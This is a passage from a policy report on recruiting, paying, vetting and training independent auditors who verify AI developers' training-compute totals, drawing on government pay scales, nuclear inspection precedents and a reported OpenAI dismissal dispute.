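Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. The salaries would come to 0.007% of that, or 0.009% (about $65 million) with 30% added for benefits, taxes and other costs.

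On the same generous assumptions, the 15 auditors in the starting case would cost about $9.8 million, or $980,000 for each of ten developers. From July to September, Anthropic spent $980,000 on its own staff about every 76 minutes.

Unvested stock can make an audit job a financial loss even when it pays a higher salary. Anthropic's stock units mostly require four years of service, so an engineer who leaves early gives up those not yet earned. Suppose an engineer has a base salary of $300,000 and is due $1 million of shares over the next two years. An audit job at $503,000 would pay $406,000 more in salary over those two years, leaving the engineer $594,000 worse off. The audit employer could cover the difference with a signing bonus if it had the permission and money to do so, but a government agency with a salary cap has neither.

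Job security would worry some candidates even if the pay were good, because an audit firm would have few clients and no legal guarantee of work. Painter told Business Insider that more company staff might join METR if there were a clear system of regulation. He has an interest in such a system because it would create work for METR. But his reasoning is plausible, since an engineer takes less risk joining a profession with a legal role than one that depends on donations or voluntary agreements.

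In the short run, higher pay also mostly moves people between employers. An audit firm that offers $500,000 can hire a cluster engineer from METR or a supercomputing centre, but that employer then has a vacancy. The number of people who have kept a 16,000-chip cluster running grows only as more people get the chance to run one.

### Special pay scales in government

Britain's AISI partly gets around civil service pay scales by adding an allowance for technical skills. Its 2025 advertisements offered senior technical staff £145,000, of which £68,770 was ordinary salary and the rest was the allowance. That is a little under $200,000, far below METR's range, yet AISI still attracted people from leading developers. The allowance and AISI's large budget probably both helped, but nobody has separated their effects.

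American financial regulation has a longer record of pay competition. Congress's audit office found that about a third of the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had left between 1998 and 2000, and low pay was a common complaint. In 2002 Congress let the SEC pay above the general federal scale, as banking regulators already did. Departures fell afterwards, but higher pay does not explain the whole drop, because the technology boom had also ended, leaving fewer attractive jobs elsewhere.

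A special pay scale can fail if hiring remains slow. The Department of Homeland Security launched one for cybersecurity experts in November 2021, with salaries of up to about $255,000. It planned to fill 150 posts in the first year but fell well short. A regulator that copied the pay without hiring faster might lose good candidates to METR or a developer while they waited.

For compute audits, the scale would need to cover very few people. Raising the pay of six engineers and machine learning specialists from the federal maximum of $197,200 to $450,000 would cost about $1.5 million a year. Lead auditors could stay closer to ordinary government pay.

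### Non-profit bodies

A non-profit can set its own salaries without changing the rules for a whole civil service. METR does this, funded mostly by donations and also by a small contract with the European AI Office. It refuses money from AI companies and employees of frontier developers. Donations have been enough so far, but donors can lose interest, and engineers may not want careers that depend on donations.

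The PCAOB, whose inspection lists KPMG obtained, has steadier funding. Congress set it up as a non-profit corporation funded by a levy on listed companies and brokers. For years its chair earned more than $670,000 and its other board members more than $540,000, several times what SEC commissioners earned. A similar body for auditing compute could easily match METR's pay.

Politicians can still reduce such salaries. The SEC approves the board's budget, and for 2026 it cut the chair's pay by about half. A law creating a compute audit body could fix its levy and pay rules for several years at a time, which would give recruits more certainty than a yearly budget.

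### Secondments

In a secondment, an employer lends a worker to another organisation for a fixed time. The worker usually keeps the same salary and pension, so the borrower only has to cover the cost of someone who has already chosen to work elsewhere, rather than compete with an AI developer's offer.

The United States has borrowed staff this way for decades. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities, state governments and some non-profits can lend staff to federal agencies for up to two years, extendable to four. The federally funded research centres that run large supercomputers also qualify. Ordinary companies don't, so agencies can't borrow developers' engineers, but they also avoid having auditors who are still employed by an AI company.

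Secondees can cost more than permanent staff. The National Science Foundation borrows many scientists this way, and its inspector general calculated that 184 of them cost an extra $6.7 million in 2012, or about $36,000 each, partly because the agency matched university salaries above the federal maximum. That is still much smaller than the gap between federal pay and METR's.

Under the earlier headcount, the audit body needs about 300 days of cluster engineering a year. At an assumed charge of $1,500 a day, borrowing the engineers on secondment would cost $450,000 a year, less than one salary at the top of METR's range. Secondments are therefore the cheapest way to cover the work in the first few years, provided the audit body also trains its own staff.

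### Mission as a motive

People sometimes turn down higher pay for work they believe in. Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* reports that when Meta was making very large offers to AI researchers in 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined to match them, and some of his staff stayed anyway. The investment firm SignalFire found that Anthropic was hiring engineers 2.68 times as fast as it was losing them, compared with 2.18 for OpenAI and 2.07 for Meta. A SignalFire partner said Anthropic's mission and culture attracted candidates.

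These ratios partly measure how fast each company was growing. By 2026, Finance.ua was reporting that SignalFire's analysts attributed Anthropic's ability to keep employees to its rising value. Amodei had a strong incentive to present loyalty as something money cannot buy. Employees probably stayed for both loyalty and money, and those who refused Meta's offers still held Anthropic shares.

Mission is a weaker advantage for auditors than it may appear, because an engineer who worries about AI risk can join Anthropic's safety staff and get equity as well. Michael Shamos of Carnegie Mellon University told Mint that mission and culture count for more when the difference in pay is not enormous. By that reasoning, an auditing firm that pays $400,000 could recruit some engineers who would turn down a government post at $150,000.

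Evaluators can also offer their staff the chance to publish, which compute auditors mostly cannot. In a small 2004 study, the economist Scott Stern compared job offers that the same young biologists had received and found that employers that let them publish offered salaries roughly a fifth to a quarter lower. METR's researchers write papers that governments and newspapers quote, whereas an auditor who finds an error in a developer's scheduler logs may never be able to talk about it. An audit body could let its engineers spend part of their time on public research into measurement methods.

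Anthropic's listing may increase the number of people who care less about salary. Until a company lists, many of its employees are rich only on paper. Once they can sell their shares, an engineer with several million dollars may not care much whether an audit job pays $300,000 or $500,000. Selling the shares would also remove a conflict of interest that could keep the engineer out of the job.

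## Confidentiality and security clearance

An auditor who checks a compute total has to see some of the developer's most valuable secrets. Every audit would therefore need a confidentiality agreement, and most would need the developer to vet the auditor to some degree. No current law appears to require auditors to hold a government security clearance. If one did, the clearance's citizenship rule would most reduce the pool of machine learning specialists, who are already among the hardest recruits to find.

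### What an auditor learns

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, and gives compute and training information as its examples of commercially sensitive material. METR (2026) sorts the company data it holds into four categories and puts architectures, training processes and release dates in the most sensitive one. A compute auditor would need much of this information.

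| Evidence | What it reveals | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory and site plans | Size and location of the cluster | Rivals planning purchases, states planning sabotage |
| Scheduler logs | When runs start, fail and finish | Rivals timing a release, investors |
| Parameter and token counts | Outline of the model's design and training | Rivals and states that want to copy it |
| Utilisation and training speed | How much the developer gets out of each chip | Anyone short of chips |
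| Lists of who can change the logs | Whose account to break into | Attackers of any kind |

Efficiency is worth most to a developer that cannot buy more chips, such as a Chinese company subject to American export controls. Raising utilisation from 40% to 45% has the same effect as adding 12.5% more chips. At the cloud price assumed earlier, a run of 1.12×10^26 FLOP costs $97.2 million at 40% utilisation and $86.4 million at 45%, so the improvement would save a rival about $10.8 million. But a rival that learns only that 45% is possible still has to work out how to reach it. The software settings that would show how are more valuable, and an auditor rarely needs a copy of them.

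Even a published compute total can reveal how much data a model was trained on. A rival that already knows the invented model has one trillion active parameters can divide 1.12×10^26 FLOP by 6×10^12 and learn that the model was trained on about 18.7 trillion tokens. A regulator could avoid this by publishing only whether a run exceeded the threshold.

In 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing information of this kind. They alleged that the engineer took more than 500 confidential files, many about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers, while secretly working with Chinese companies.

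Audit firms would be targets too. In March 2026, someone stole a METR access key for public AI models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, according to METR. In May, hackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models, probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing their passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left some sensitive model outputs accessible through a public website, but it found no sign that the attackers got them. A compute audit firm could hold secrets from ten developers, so one break-in might expose them all.

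### One auditor, several competitors

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that AI companies fear evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

A similar ban could more than double the number of compute auditors needed. If each auditor could work for only one developer in a given year, each of the ten developers in the earlier headcount would need at least one person from each of the four skill groups. That makes 40 people, including ten cluster engineers instead of three or four, although there is only enough work for 15. Each person would be busy for about 68 of their 180 audit days. If the ban covered only the weeks of an audit, 15 people could still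 cover all ten developers, but they would remember what they had learned at one when they moved to the next.

METR works with several competing developers by limiting who knows what. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only researchers involved in evaluating an unreleased model can see its outputs, and everyone refers to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". New staff practise deflecting awkward questions. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as meeting titles on room displays, bets on prediction markets, and telling someone that METR does *not* have access to a model.

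Compute auditors would face a version of that last problem. If they always visited a data center two weeks after a training run ended, anyone who saw them arrive would know a new model was close. Visits on fixed dates would reveal less. Auditors of a listed company would also have to avoid trading its shares, and probably its competitors' shares, because they might know a large run had failed.

An engineer can compare two clients even if they have codenames. An engineer who has seen one developer reach 45% utilisation will rightly question another's claim of 40%, but asking "Why not 45%?" reveals to the second developer that someone has reached that figure. A regulator could instead give auditors a range of normal values based on all ten developers. It should not publish an average for only two developers, because each could use its own figure to calculate the other's.

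### Agreements, company vetting and clearances

People often treat three different barriers as one.

| Barrier | Who decides | What it protects | Which compute audits need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Developer and auditor, by contract | The developer's secrets | All |
| Company vetting | Developer | Its buildings, systems and staff | Most, since auditors need access to sites and logs |
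| Government security clearance | Government | Classified information | Only audits that use classified evidence or enter classified sites |

A confidentiality agreement determines what an auditor may publish. Reuters found that some existing contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Anthropic groups evaluators into tiers by how much it trusts them. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, evaluators in the first tier need approval to publish. Those in the second and third tiers don't, but Anthropic may require narrow redactions, which the evaluators can publicly dispute.

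Redactions can still remove much of a report's evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) freely shares its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing the details could help other companies go faster.

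Redaction would be less of a problem for a compute audit, because the public mainly needs to know whether the total is correct and whether it exceeds a threshold. The regulator needs the evidence too, so the confidentiality agreement must let the auditor hand it over. The EU's AI Act already requires authorities, and others involved in applying it, to protect trade secrets.

Company vetting could be a bigger obstacle. Reuters reported that even METR's six researchers inside Anthropic are not allowed to see model architecture, customer data or legally privileged information. If Anthropic treated compute auditors the same way, they could not use the architecture method to check a compute total or compare the claimed utilisation with the speed of training. They would have to rely on the hardware method and could not independently check whether utilisation was 40% or 45%.

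A developer could also use vetting to keep out an auditor it considers too strict. A regulator could prevent this by listing acceptable grounds for refusal, such as a criminal conviction for theft or a job offer from a competitor, and by hearing appeals.

None of the laws or pledges covered earlier appears to require a security clearance for an audit of training compute. An auditor would need one to inspect a training run on a classified government system, or to compare a developer's report with secret intelligence about hidden data centers. Clearance would not entitle the auditor to see a company's trade secrets. Clearance investigators check for problems such as foreign influence, debt and crime, so they may miss someone who hopes to work for a rival AI company.

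American export rules can restrict some foreign auditors even when the information they review is unclassified. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but permanent residents are exempt. Scheduler logs are unlikely to contain controlled technology, though detailed chip designs might.

### Clearance times and citizenship rules

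In the United States, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency handles most clearance investigations. In late 2024, the fastest 90% of its cases averaged about 138 days for a new Secret clearance and 249 days for Top Secret. The agency cut its backlog by about a quarter during 2025, so the wait may be shorter now. If a Top Secret clearance still took 249 days, a replacement for a departing cluster engineer would miss about 123 of the year's 180 audit days. An audit firm could not easily clear people in advance, because an agency or an approved contractor must sponsor each applicant and show that they need access.

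Normally, only American citizens can hold a clearance, though dual citizenship does not automatically disqualify them. Foreign nationals, including permanent residents, can get limited access, up to Secret, for a specific job if they have rare expertise.

Britain's system depends more on residence. Security Check (SC), which most people need for regular access to secret material, normally requires five years of UK residence. Developed Vetting (DV), for the most sensitive posts, normally requires ten. The government's vetting service has targets of about 25 days for most SC cases and about 95 for most DV cases, though the National Audit Office found in 2023 that the service had been missing its targets. Some posts are open only to British nationals, but AISI has said in job advertisements that it may be able to hire people of any nationality.

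A citizenship rule matters because so many AI specialists come from abroad. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, traced the authors of papers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading AI conference. Of the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 37% had earned their first degree in the United States and 38% in China. A first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, and many immigrants later become citizens. If everyone with an American first degree is a citizen, and a share *n* of the others have been naturalised, then

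share who are citizens = 0.37 + 0.63*n*

With *n* at zero, a quarter or a half, the rule would exclude 63%, 47% or 32% of these researchers.

Most compute auditors would not be AI researchers, though. The example below assumes that each of the 15 posts in the previous section's budget would attract five good candidates in the United States without a citizenship rule. The citizen shares are also assumptions, except the last, which uses the middle estimate above.

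| Skill group | Posts | Candidates without the rule | Assumed share of citizens | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | 6 | 30 | 90% | 27 |
| Information security | 3 | 15 | 85% | 13 |
| Cluster engineering | 4 | 20 | 70% | 14 |
| Machine learning | 2 | 10 | 53% | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 75 | | 59 |

Requiring security clearance for every audit would cut the whole pool by about a fifth and the machine learning pool by about half. Five candidates could still fill two posts, but filling them would cost more if several of the five owned shares in developers or disliked the pay. It would cost less to require clearance only for the few audits that involve classified evidence, and to borrow people for those audits from national laboratories, where some staff are already cleared.

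### How nuclear inspectors keep secrets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspectors from dozens of countries to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under its Statute, competence and integrity are the main hiring criteria, but the agency should also recruit from as wide a range of countries as possible. Inspectors usually have a technical degree and several years of relevant experience, and start on fixed-term contracts. They may not take instructions from any government, including their own.

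Under the IAEA's standard agreement, a country can refuse an individual inspector. The agency sends the country the person's name, nationality and qualifications, and the country has 30 days to answer. It can also withdraw its consent later. In either case, the agency proposes someone else, and if repeated refusals obstruct inspections, it refers the matter to its board of governors. Under a newer protocol, a country that doesn't answer within three months is considered to have consented.

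Countries can abuse their right to reject inspectors. In 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors, and the agency's director general said that Iran had removed about a third of the most experienced inspectors assigned to the country. Inspections could continue, but with less expertise.

The IAEA protects what inspectors learn mainly by limiting what they collect. It may ask only for the information it needs, and may share it only with staff whose work requires it and, where necessary, the board. If a country considers the design of a plant especially sensitive, inspectors can study the documents in that country without taking copies. In uranium enrichment plants, where the machines are secret, inspectors may follow agreed routes through the halls and leave after a set time.

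Compute auditing could borrow most of these rules, but the right to refuse individuals works much better with hundreds of inspectors than with 15. If a developer rejected two of the profession's four cluster engineers, the other two would have to do all its audits, and rejecting all four would stop the audits. A regulator could let each developer refuse one auditor without giving a reason and require evidence for any further refusal.

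Nuclear inspectors also work under a treaty. The board can report a country that obstructs them to the UN Security Council, while a developer that shuts out a voluntary auditor may face nothing worse than bad publicity. Inspectors also have less commercial incentive to leak what they learn. They mostly account for nuclear material, and knowing how many kilograms a plant holds does not help another country run its own plant better. A compute auditor learns how efficiently a developer trains its models, which would help rival developers, and those rivals are also the auditor's likely next employers.

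### The OpenAI dismissals

Developers' staff also need confidentiality rules, because they have to answer auditors' questions. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how unclear those rules can be. On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the incident.

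OpenAI said three employees it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. AFP added that the alleged violations included work involving an outside evaluator, though the statement it quoted does not mention one. Forlini (2026) wrote in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to communication with METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

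Two of the three did make that link. In a social media post that Forlini quoted, Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added.

Balesni said he lost his job for "speaking too much to third-party safety organisations", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Wang said OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email.

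The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of the investigation. OpenAI began investigating after a news site published a story on 1 September about the design of its Astra model. The company suspected the three researchers of leaking to an outside safety researcher, whom METR had contracted to help with the Hugging Face investigation. Security staff asked the three to unlock their phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, a private messaging app. The outside researcher denies leaking confidential information to the news site. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

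Korbak, Wang and Balesni also deny the leak. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, they wrote that the company was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. They also wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and that Wang had asked OpenAI to end her access to the executive's email. They asked the company to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

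OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It has not published its evidence, and there appears to be no independent finding on which account is right. The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but METR was one of the four evaluators it signed agreements with in November.

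A compute audit would need clearer rules about what the developer's staff may tell auditors. An auditor who finds an unexplained gap in the scheduler logs has to ask the engineers who ran the cluster, and they will say little if they think an honest answer could get them fired. The developer and the auditor could agree in writing on who may answer questions, which subjects are off limits and which channel to use. That channel should keep every message, since auditors need a record of the explanations they relied on.

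### Ways to need fewer trusted people

The simplest way to limit leaks is a reading room, where auditors examine records on the developer's premises and take away only approved notes. This protects a long file of software settings well, but auditors can still remember a number like 45%. A reading room also slows the work. If half of the 60 person-days for each training run took twice as long, the earlier headcount would rise from 15 to about 18.

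If auditors read records in a room the developer controls, the developer might leave something out, even by accident. The safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. Reuters reported that they needed six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Compute auditors should therefore be able to search the scheduler's records themselves instead of reading a selection.

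An audit team can also divide the evidence among its members. A cluster engineer could calculate the total compute from the chips and hours while a machine learning specialist calculates it from the parameters and tokens, and the lead auditor would compare only the two totals. To test utilisation in the invented run, the specialist would multiply 2.4 million tokens a second by 6×10^12 operations per token and give the engineer the result, 1.44×10^19 operations a second. The engineer would divide this by the cluster's peak of 3.2×10^19 and get 45%, without learning the size of the model.

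The team should not split the inputs to a single method among its members. In the earlier example of nine lost days, the total was wrong because it combined 81 days of training with a utilisation figure averaged over 90 days. Two people who each saw only one of those numbers would be even more likely to miss the mistake.

Dividing the evidence means fewer auditors would know the most valuable secrets, although it does not reduce the total number of auditors. In the budgeted team of 15, only the two machine learning specialists would need to see model architectures. If a government then required clearance for just those two, its citizenship rule would apply to machine learning specialists, the group with the fewest citizens.

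Technical methods could let auditors confirm a figure without seeing the data behind it. For a similar problem in arms control, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked from 1996 to 2002 to develop equipment that would measure plutonium from weapons and show inspectors only whether it met agreed criteria, keeping the measurements secret. For a compute audit, the developer and the auditor could both inspect a small program, then run it on the developer's records in a sealed computer. The program would output only whether the total compute exceeds 10^26 FLOP.

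Cryptography offers another way to do this. The developer publishes a digital fingerprint of its job records, which commits it to those records without disclosing them. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof that the records add up to less than the threshold, which anyone can check without seeing the records. This should take little computation, because the proof covers only some multiplication and addition. Proving that the training happened as recorded is far harder. Kaizen, a research system from 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a model with 10 million parameters, one hundred-thousandth the size of the invented model.

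Both methods would accept records that the developer had falsified from the start. People would still have to count chips, read electricity meters and look for computing jobs missing from the records, but most of them would never need to see the model's design. The regulator would also have to limit how many questions the auditor could put to the program. If the total lay between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, an auditor could estimate it to within about 4% by asking seven yes-or-no questions about different thresholds.

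## Building and training mixed audit teams

Hardly anyone has all four groups of skills, so an audit needs a team that combines them. A team of five could audit one large training run, with no member needed for more than six weeks. Training these people may take longer than finding them, since US nuclear inspectors have up to two years to qualify. A regulator could start sooner by putting experienced assurance professionals in charge and giving engineers narrower tasks that they can learn in months.

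### A team for one run

The earlier headcount allowed 60 person-days for each run. The table shows one plausible way to divide them.

| Member | Days | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Lead auditor, from an assurance profession | 28 | Count chips, judge errors, write and sign the report |
| Cluster engineer | 15 | Read the logs and power records, test utilisation |
| Machine learning specialist | 8 | Say which kinds of job count, recompute the total from the architecture |
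| Information security specialist | 5 | Find out whether anyone could have altered the logs |
| Independent reviewer | 4 | Examine the whole file before the lead auditor issues the report |

This division fits the 15 posts budgeted in the section on pay. After 20 runs, those 15 people would have 1,500 days left between them, which is exactly the number the annual reviews require.

Emissions verification already uses mixed teams. Under the European Commission's rules, a technical expert works under the direction and full responsibility of the lead auditor. The expert must also understand the basics of auditing data, including sampling and materiality, so a cluster engineer would need some training before joining an audit under a similar rule.

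The independent reviewer must be qualified to lead an audit, and must call in a technical expert for any question outside their competence. In a compute audit, that expert should be a second cluster engineer, because the first engineer would be checking their own work. At one day per run, this work would take only 20 days a year, but a firm with a single engineer would have to bring in someone else. The emissions rules forbid verifiers to outsource the review but let them contract individuals to help. A similar rule would let a firm borrow an engineer from a national laboratory.

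### Gaps between team members

Every member of a team can do their own task well and the total can still be wrong.

| Step | Who does it | What could go wrong between members |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which runs count | Machine learning specialist | The specialist lists a kind of job that nobody then looks for in the logs |
| Reconcile the number of chips | Lead auditor | The engineer never hears that some chips left during the run |
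| Read scheduler logs | Cluster engineer | The logs cover only the clusters that the lead auditor asked about |
| Test whether someone altered the logs | Information security specialist | The specialist tests the original logs, but the engineer works from a copy |
| Check electricity records | Cluster engineer | The lead auditor collects readings for the building, and the engineer takes them for the cluster's |
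| Recompute the total | Engineer and machine learning specialist | Two inputs cover different periods |
| Judge errors and write the report | Lead auditor | The lead auditor accepts a technical opinion that nobody else has tested |

Reinforcement learning could expose the first of these gaps. The machine learning specialist notes that the compute used to generate the model's answers counts toward the training total, but the lead auditor requests only the training cluster's logs, and the engineer adds those up correctly. If other machines generated the answers, the total omits that compute. At about two operations per parameter for each token, generating 234 billion tokens of answers would be enough to push the hypothetical run from 9.95×10^25 FLOP past 10^26.

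Brundage and colleagues warn that responsibility can become diluted when several organisations share an audit, and want the lead auditor to answer for all of it, including subcontracted work. This gives the lead auditor a reason to look for gaps, and a simple grid would help find them. It would list the kinds of job that count towards the compute total down one side and the developer's clusters along the other. Each box would need a compute figure or a reason for leaving it at zero, so even a lead auditor who knows nothing about clusters could notice an empty one. Team members who pass a figure to each other should also record its source, the period it covers and what it leaves out.

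Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and criteria before they know the results. For a compute audit, the team would agree on the counting rules and what evidence could settle the utilisation figure before calculating a total. Otherwise, a team that knows 40% utilisation would put the run below the threshold may be tempted to stop looking for evidence once it finds some support for that figure.

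Taking responsibility can also be expensive. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors have far less money than developers and might refuse the riskiest work for fear of lawsuits. They suggest narrow legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. A lead auditor who has to sign off on an engineer's judgement about a run near 10^26 FLOP would have good reason to ask for that protection.

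### Two training routes

A regulator can teach engineers to audit or teach auditors about clusters. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) offers a well-documented precedent for the first route. Under its manual, *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025), recruits have 24 months to complete their training. They first earn a basic certificate, which takes several months, depending on experience (NRC, 2023), and lets them carry out limited inspections under close supervision.

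To qualify fully, most recruits then face a board of at least three people, whose chair cannot be their immediate supervisor. The session usually lasts about two hours. Future resident inspectors, who will be based at a power plant, instead take a practical test in a simulated environment. The NRC tells boards to keep technical questions to a minimum and use realistic scenarios to test how candidates apply what they know. A compute audit board could similarly give an engineer logs with a missing job and a developer's plausible excuse for the gap.

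The 24 months are a deadline, not a measured average, and the NRC gives recruits credit for earlier training and experience. But nuclear inspectors learn established procedures. Compute auditing has no standard method yet, so someone would have to write the procedures before anyone could teach them. Other assurance qualifications can take longer. ISACA normally requires five years of relevant work for its information-systems auditing certificate, although it can waive up to three.

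Auditors who want to learn about clusters are most comparable to an NRC inspector who changes field. The inspector has two years to meet the new requirements, but need not repeat shared training or face another board. NRC (2021) also describes a proposed "partial qualification" that would let some reactor inspectors inspect storage sites for spent nuclear fuel without qualifying fully in that field. An emissions verifier could likewise get a partial qualification to count chips and reconcile invoices, while an engineer checks utilisation.

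| Training | Closest precedent | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer learns to serve as a technical expert | NRC basic certificate | Several months |
| Engineer learns to lead an audit | Full NRC qualification | Up to two years, perhaps longer |
| Auditor learns to question a cluster engineer | NRC inspector who changes field | Up to two years, less with credit for shared training |
| Auditor learns to replace a cluster engineer | No close precedent | Probably several years |

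The last row is the least attractive, because an auditor can learn the theory of utilisation quickly but has to see many faults to recognise a false excuse. A placement at a supercomputing centre would help most during a large run. If failures came every three hours, as in the invented run, an auditor could see hundreds diagnosed in a three-month placement.

Commercial training may move faster. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic invests $100m to train AI engineers* describes an academy where trainees begin with a simulated exercise and then work on real cases under supervision. Anthropic expects to issue the first certificates in early 2027 and wants to certify 10,000 people by the end of that year. These are still plans, and the trainees are learning to apply AI in businesses, which is close to what many of them already do. Moving from running a cluster to auditing is a much bigger change.

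Training also has to continue after people qualify. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods used to evaluate them. The way compute is calculated changes little, but developers keep adding training stages and buying new chips. An NRC operations inspector who moves to a new site must train on that reactor maker's design. A compute auditor moving from a cluster of Nvidia chips to one of Google's own chips would need similar training.

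Trainees would have few audits to learn from. If each of the year's 20 runs took one trainee and each trainee had to work on four, only five people could qualify each year. The first group would also have no qualified compute auditors to supervise or examine them. The NRC allows a senior official to approve another route to qualification if it covers the same competencies. For the first compute auditors, a regulator could appoint a board made up of an emissions lead auditor, a supercomputing engineer and one of its own officials.

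### Accreditation in tiers

Brundage and colleagues propose a programme to accredit AI auditors at several levels. The lowest level would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could add endorsements in specialties such as information security or biosecurity, and organisations could earn accreditation through their qualified staff and quality controls. People without accreditation could still do limited tasks, such as technical analysis, which would let them learn on the job.

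This suits a mixed team, because the cluster engineer could start work before learning to lead an audit. Brundage and colleagues describe compute accounting as a way to detect undisclosed models, but they do not include compute among their example specialties. A compute endorsement would have to test different skills from one in biosecurity.

One proposal is for an independent body to accredit auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. The body could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. This would work unusually well for compute, because two teams given the same logs should arrive at nearly the same total. If their totals differed by 10%, the body could trace the difference to a particular input.

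California's system also has two levels, but its compulsory register is less demanding. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that a firm must list any relevant certifications it holds and describe its procedures. These listings would help a developer find a firm with a compute endorsement, but only after such an endorsement had been created.

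### Recruiting academics

Brundage and colleagues see universities as an especially promising source of auditors. Graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors already have many of the technical skills, and some would welcome the extra income and experience. The group argues that it may be hard to find enough disinterested auditors quickly without them.

One objection is that AI companies hire most of these people. Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into the private sector. The best broad survey, by the Computing Research Association (CRA), gives a somewhat lower figure for computing as a whole. Among people who earned computing doctorates at American universities in 2025 and whose next job was known, 61.7% went into industry, 32.2% stayed in academia and 2.9% joined the government. The survey has no employment information for 578 of the 2,093 graduates, so industry's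 true share could be from 45% to 72%.

The trend is less clear. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% from 2022 to 2024, that the share going to industry stayed flat, and that all the growth went to academia. These claims conflict, because a flat share of a growing total would mean more people going into industry too. If the number going to industry stayed flat instead, a 70% share would have fallen to about 57%. CRA's figures for all computing doctorates also show a fall in the share going to industry, from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024 in departments that reported every year, but the share was back up to 61.4% in 2025. The shift towards academia may therefore have been brief.

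Compute auditing needs very few machine learning specialists. The two machine learning posts in the budget amount to 360 days of work a year, which 12 academics could cover by giving 30 days each. CRA counted 488 new PhD graduates from American universities going into academia in 2025. Few of them will have seen a frontier training run, but the specialist's task is narrow.

Independence is a bigger problem, because at CRA's average rate, seven of 12 graduate students would go into industry when they finished, some of them perhaps to developers they had just audited. Hatheway adds that researchers who stay in academia rely on corporate partnerships for computing power. A professor with a permanent job and no such partnership would be a safer choice than a student about to apply for work. Recruiting academics would do less to fill the cluster engineering posts, since running a large cluster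 is rarely part of a doctorate.

### How many candidates remain

A simple calculation shows how quickly barriers can shrink a pool. Suppose 1,000 people have suitable skills. If 50% meet the nationality rules, 60% have no conflict of interest that would bar them and 30% would accept the pay, then:

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 90 people

The percentages are illustrative, and multiplying them assumes that the barriers are independent, which they probably aren't. People who have never worked for a developer are less likely to own its shares and more likely to find an auditor's salary attractive. If 45% of those without a conflict would accept the pay, but only 7.5% of those with one, the overall acceptance rate is still 30%, yet 135 people remain. Passing one barrier could also make passing another less likely. For example, citizens might have better-paid options in defence work that are closed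 to foreigners.

| Assumption | People left |
|---|---|
| The barriers are independent | 90 |
| People without conflicts accept the pay more often (45% against 7.5%) | 135 |
| Citizens accept the pay less often (20% against 40%) | 60 |
| Everyone who would accept the pay also passes the other two tests | 300 |
| Nobody who would accept the pay passes both of the other tests | 0 |

A regulator therefore cannot work out from the three percentages alone whether it has 300 candidates or none. It would need to survey the same people about all three barriers, or at least ask only those who had passed the other tests about pay.

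Counting all candidates in a single pool also hides shortages of particular skills. Sixty candidates for 15 posts would be four per post, but most of them might be accountants. Suppose only 50 of the 1,000 people are engineers who have run very large clusters. If half meet the nationality rules, half of those have no disqualifying conflict of interest, and 15% of the rest would accept the pay, fewer than two engineers are left for four posts.

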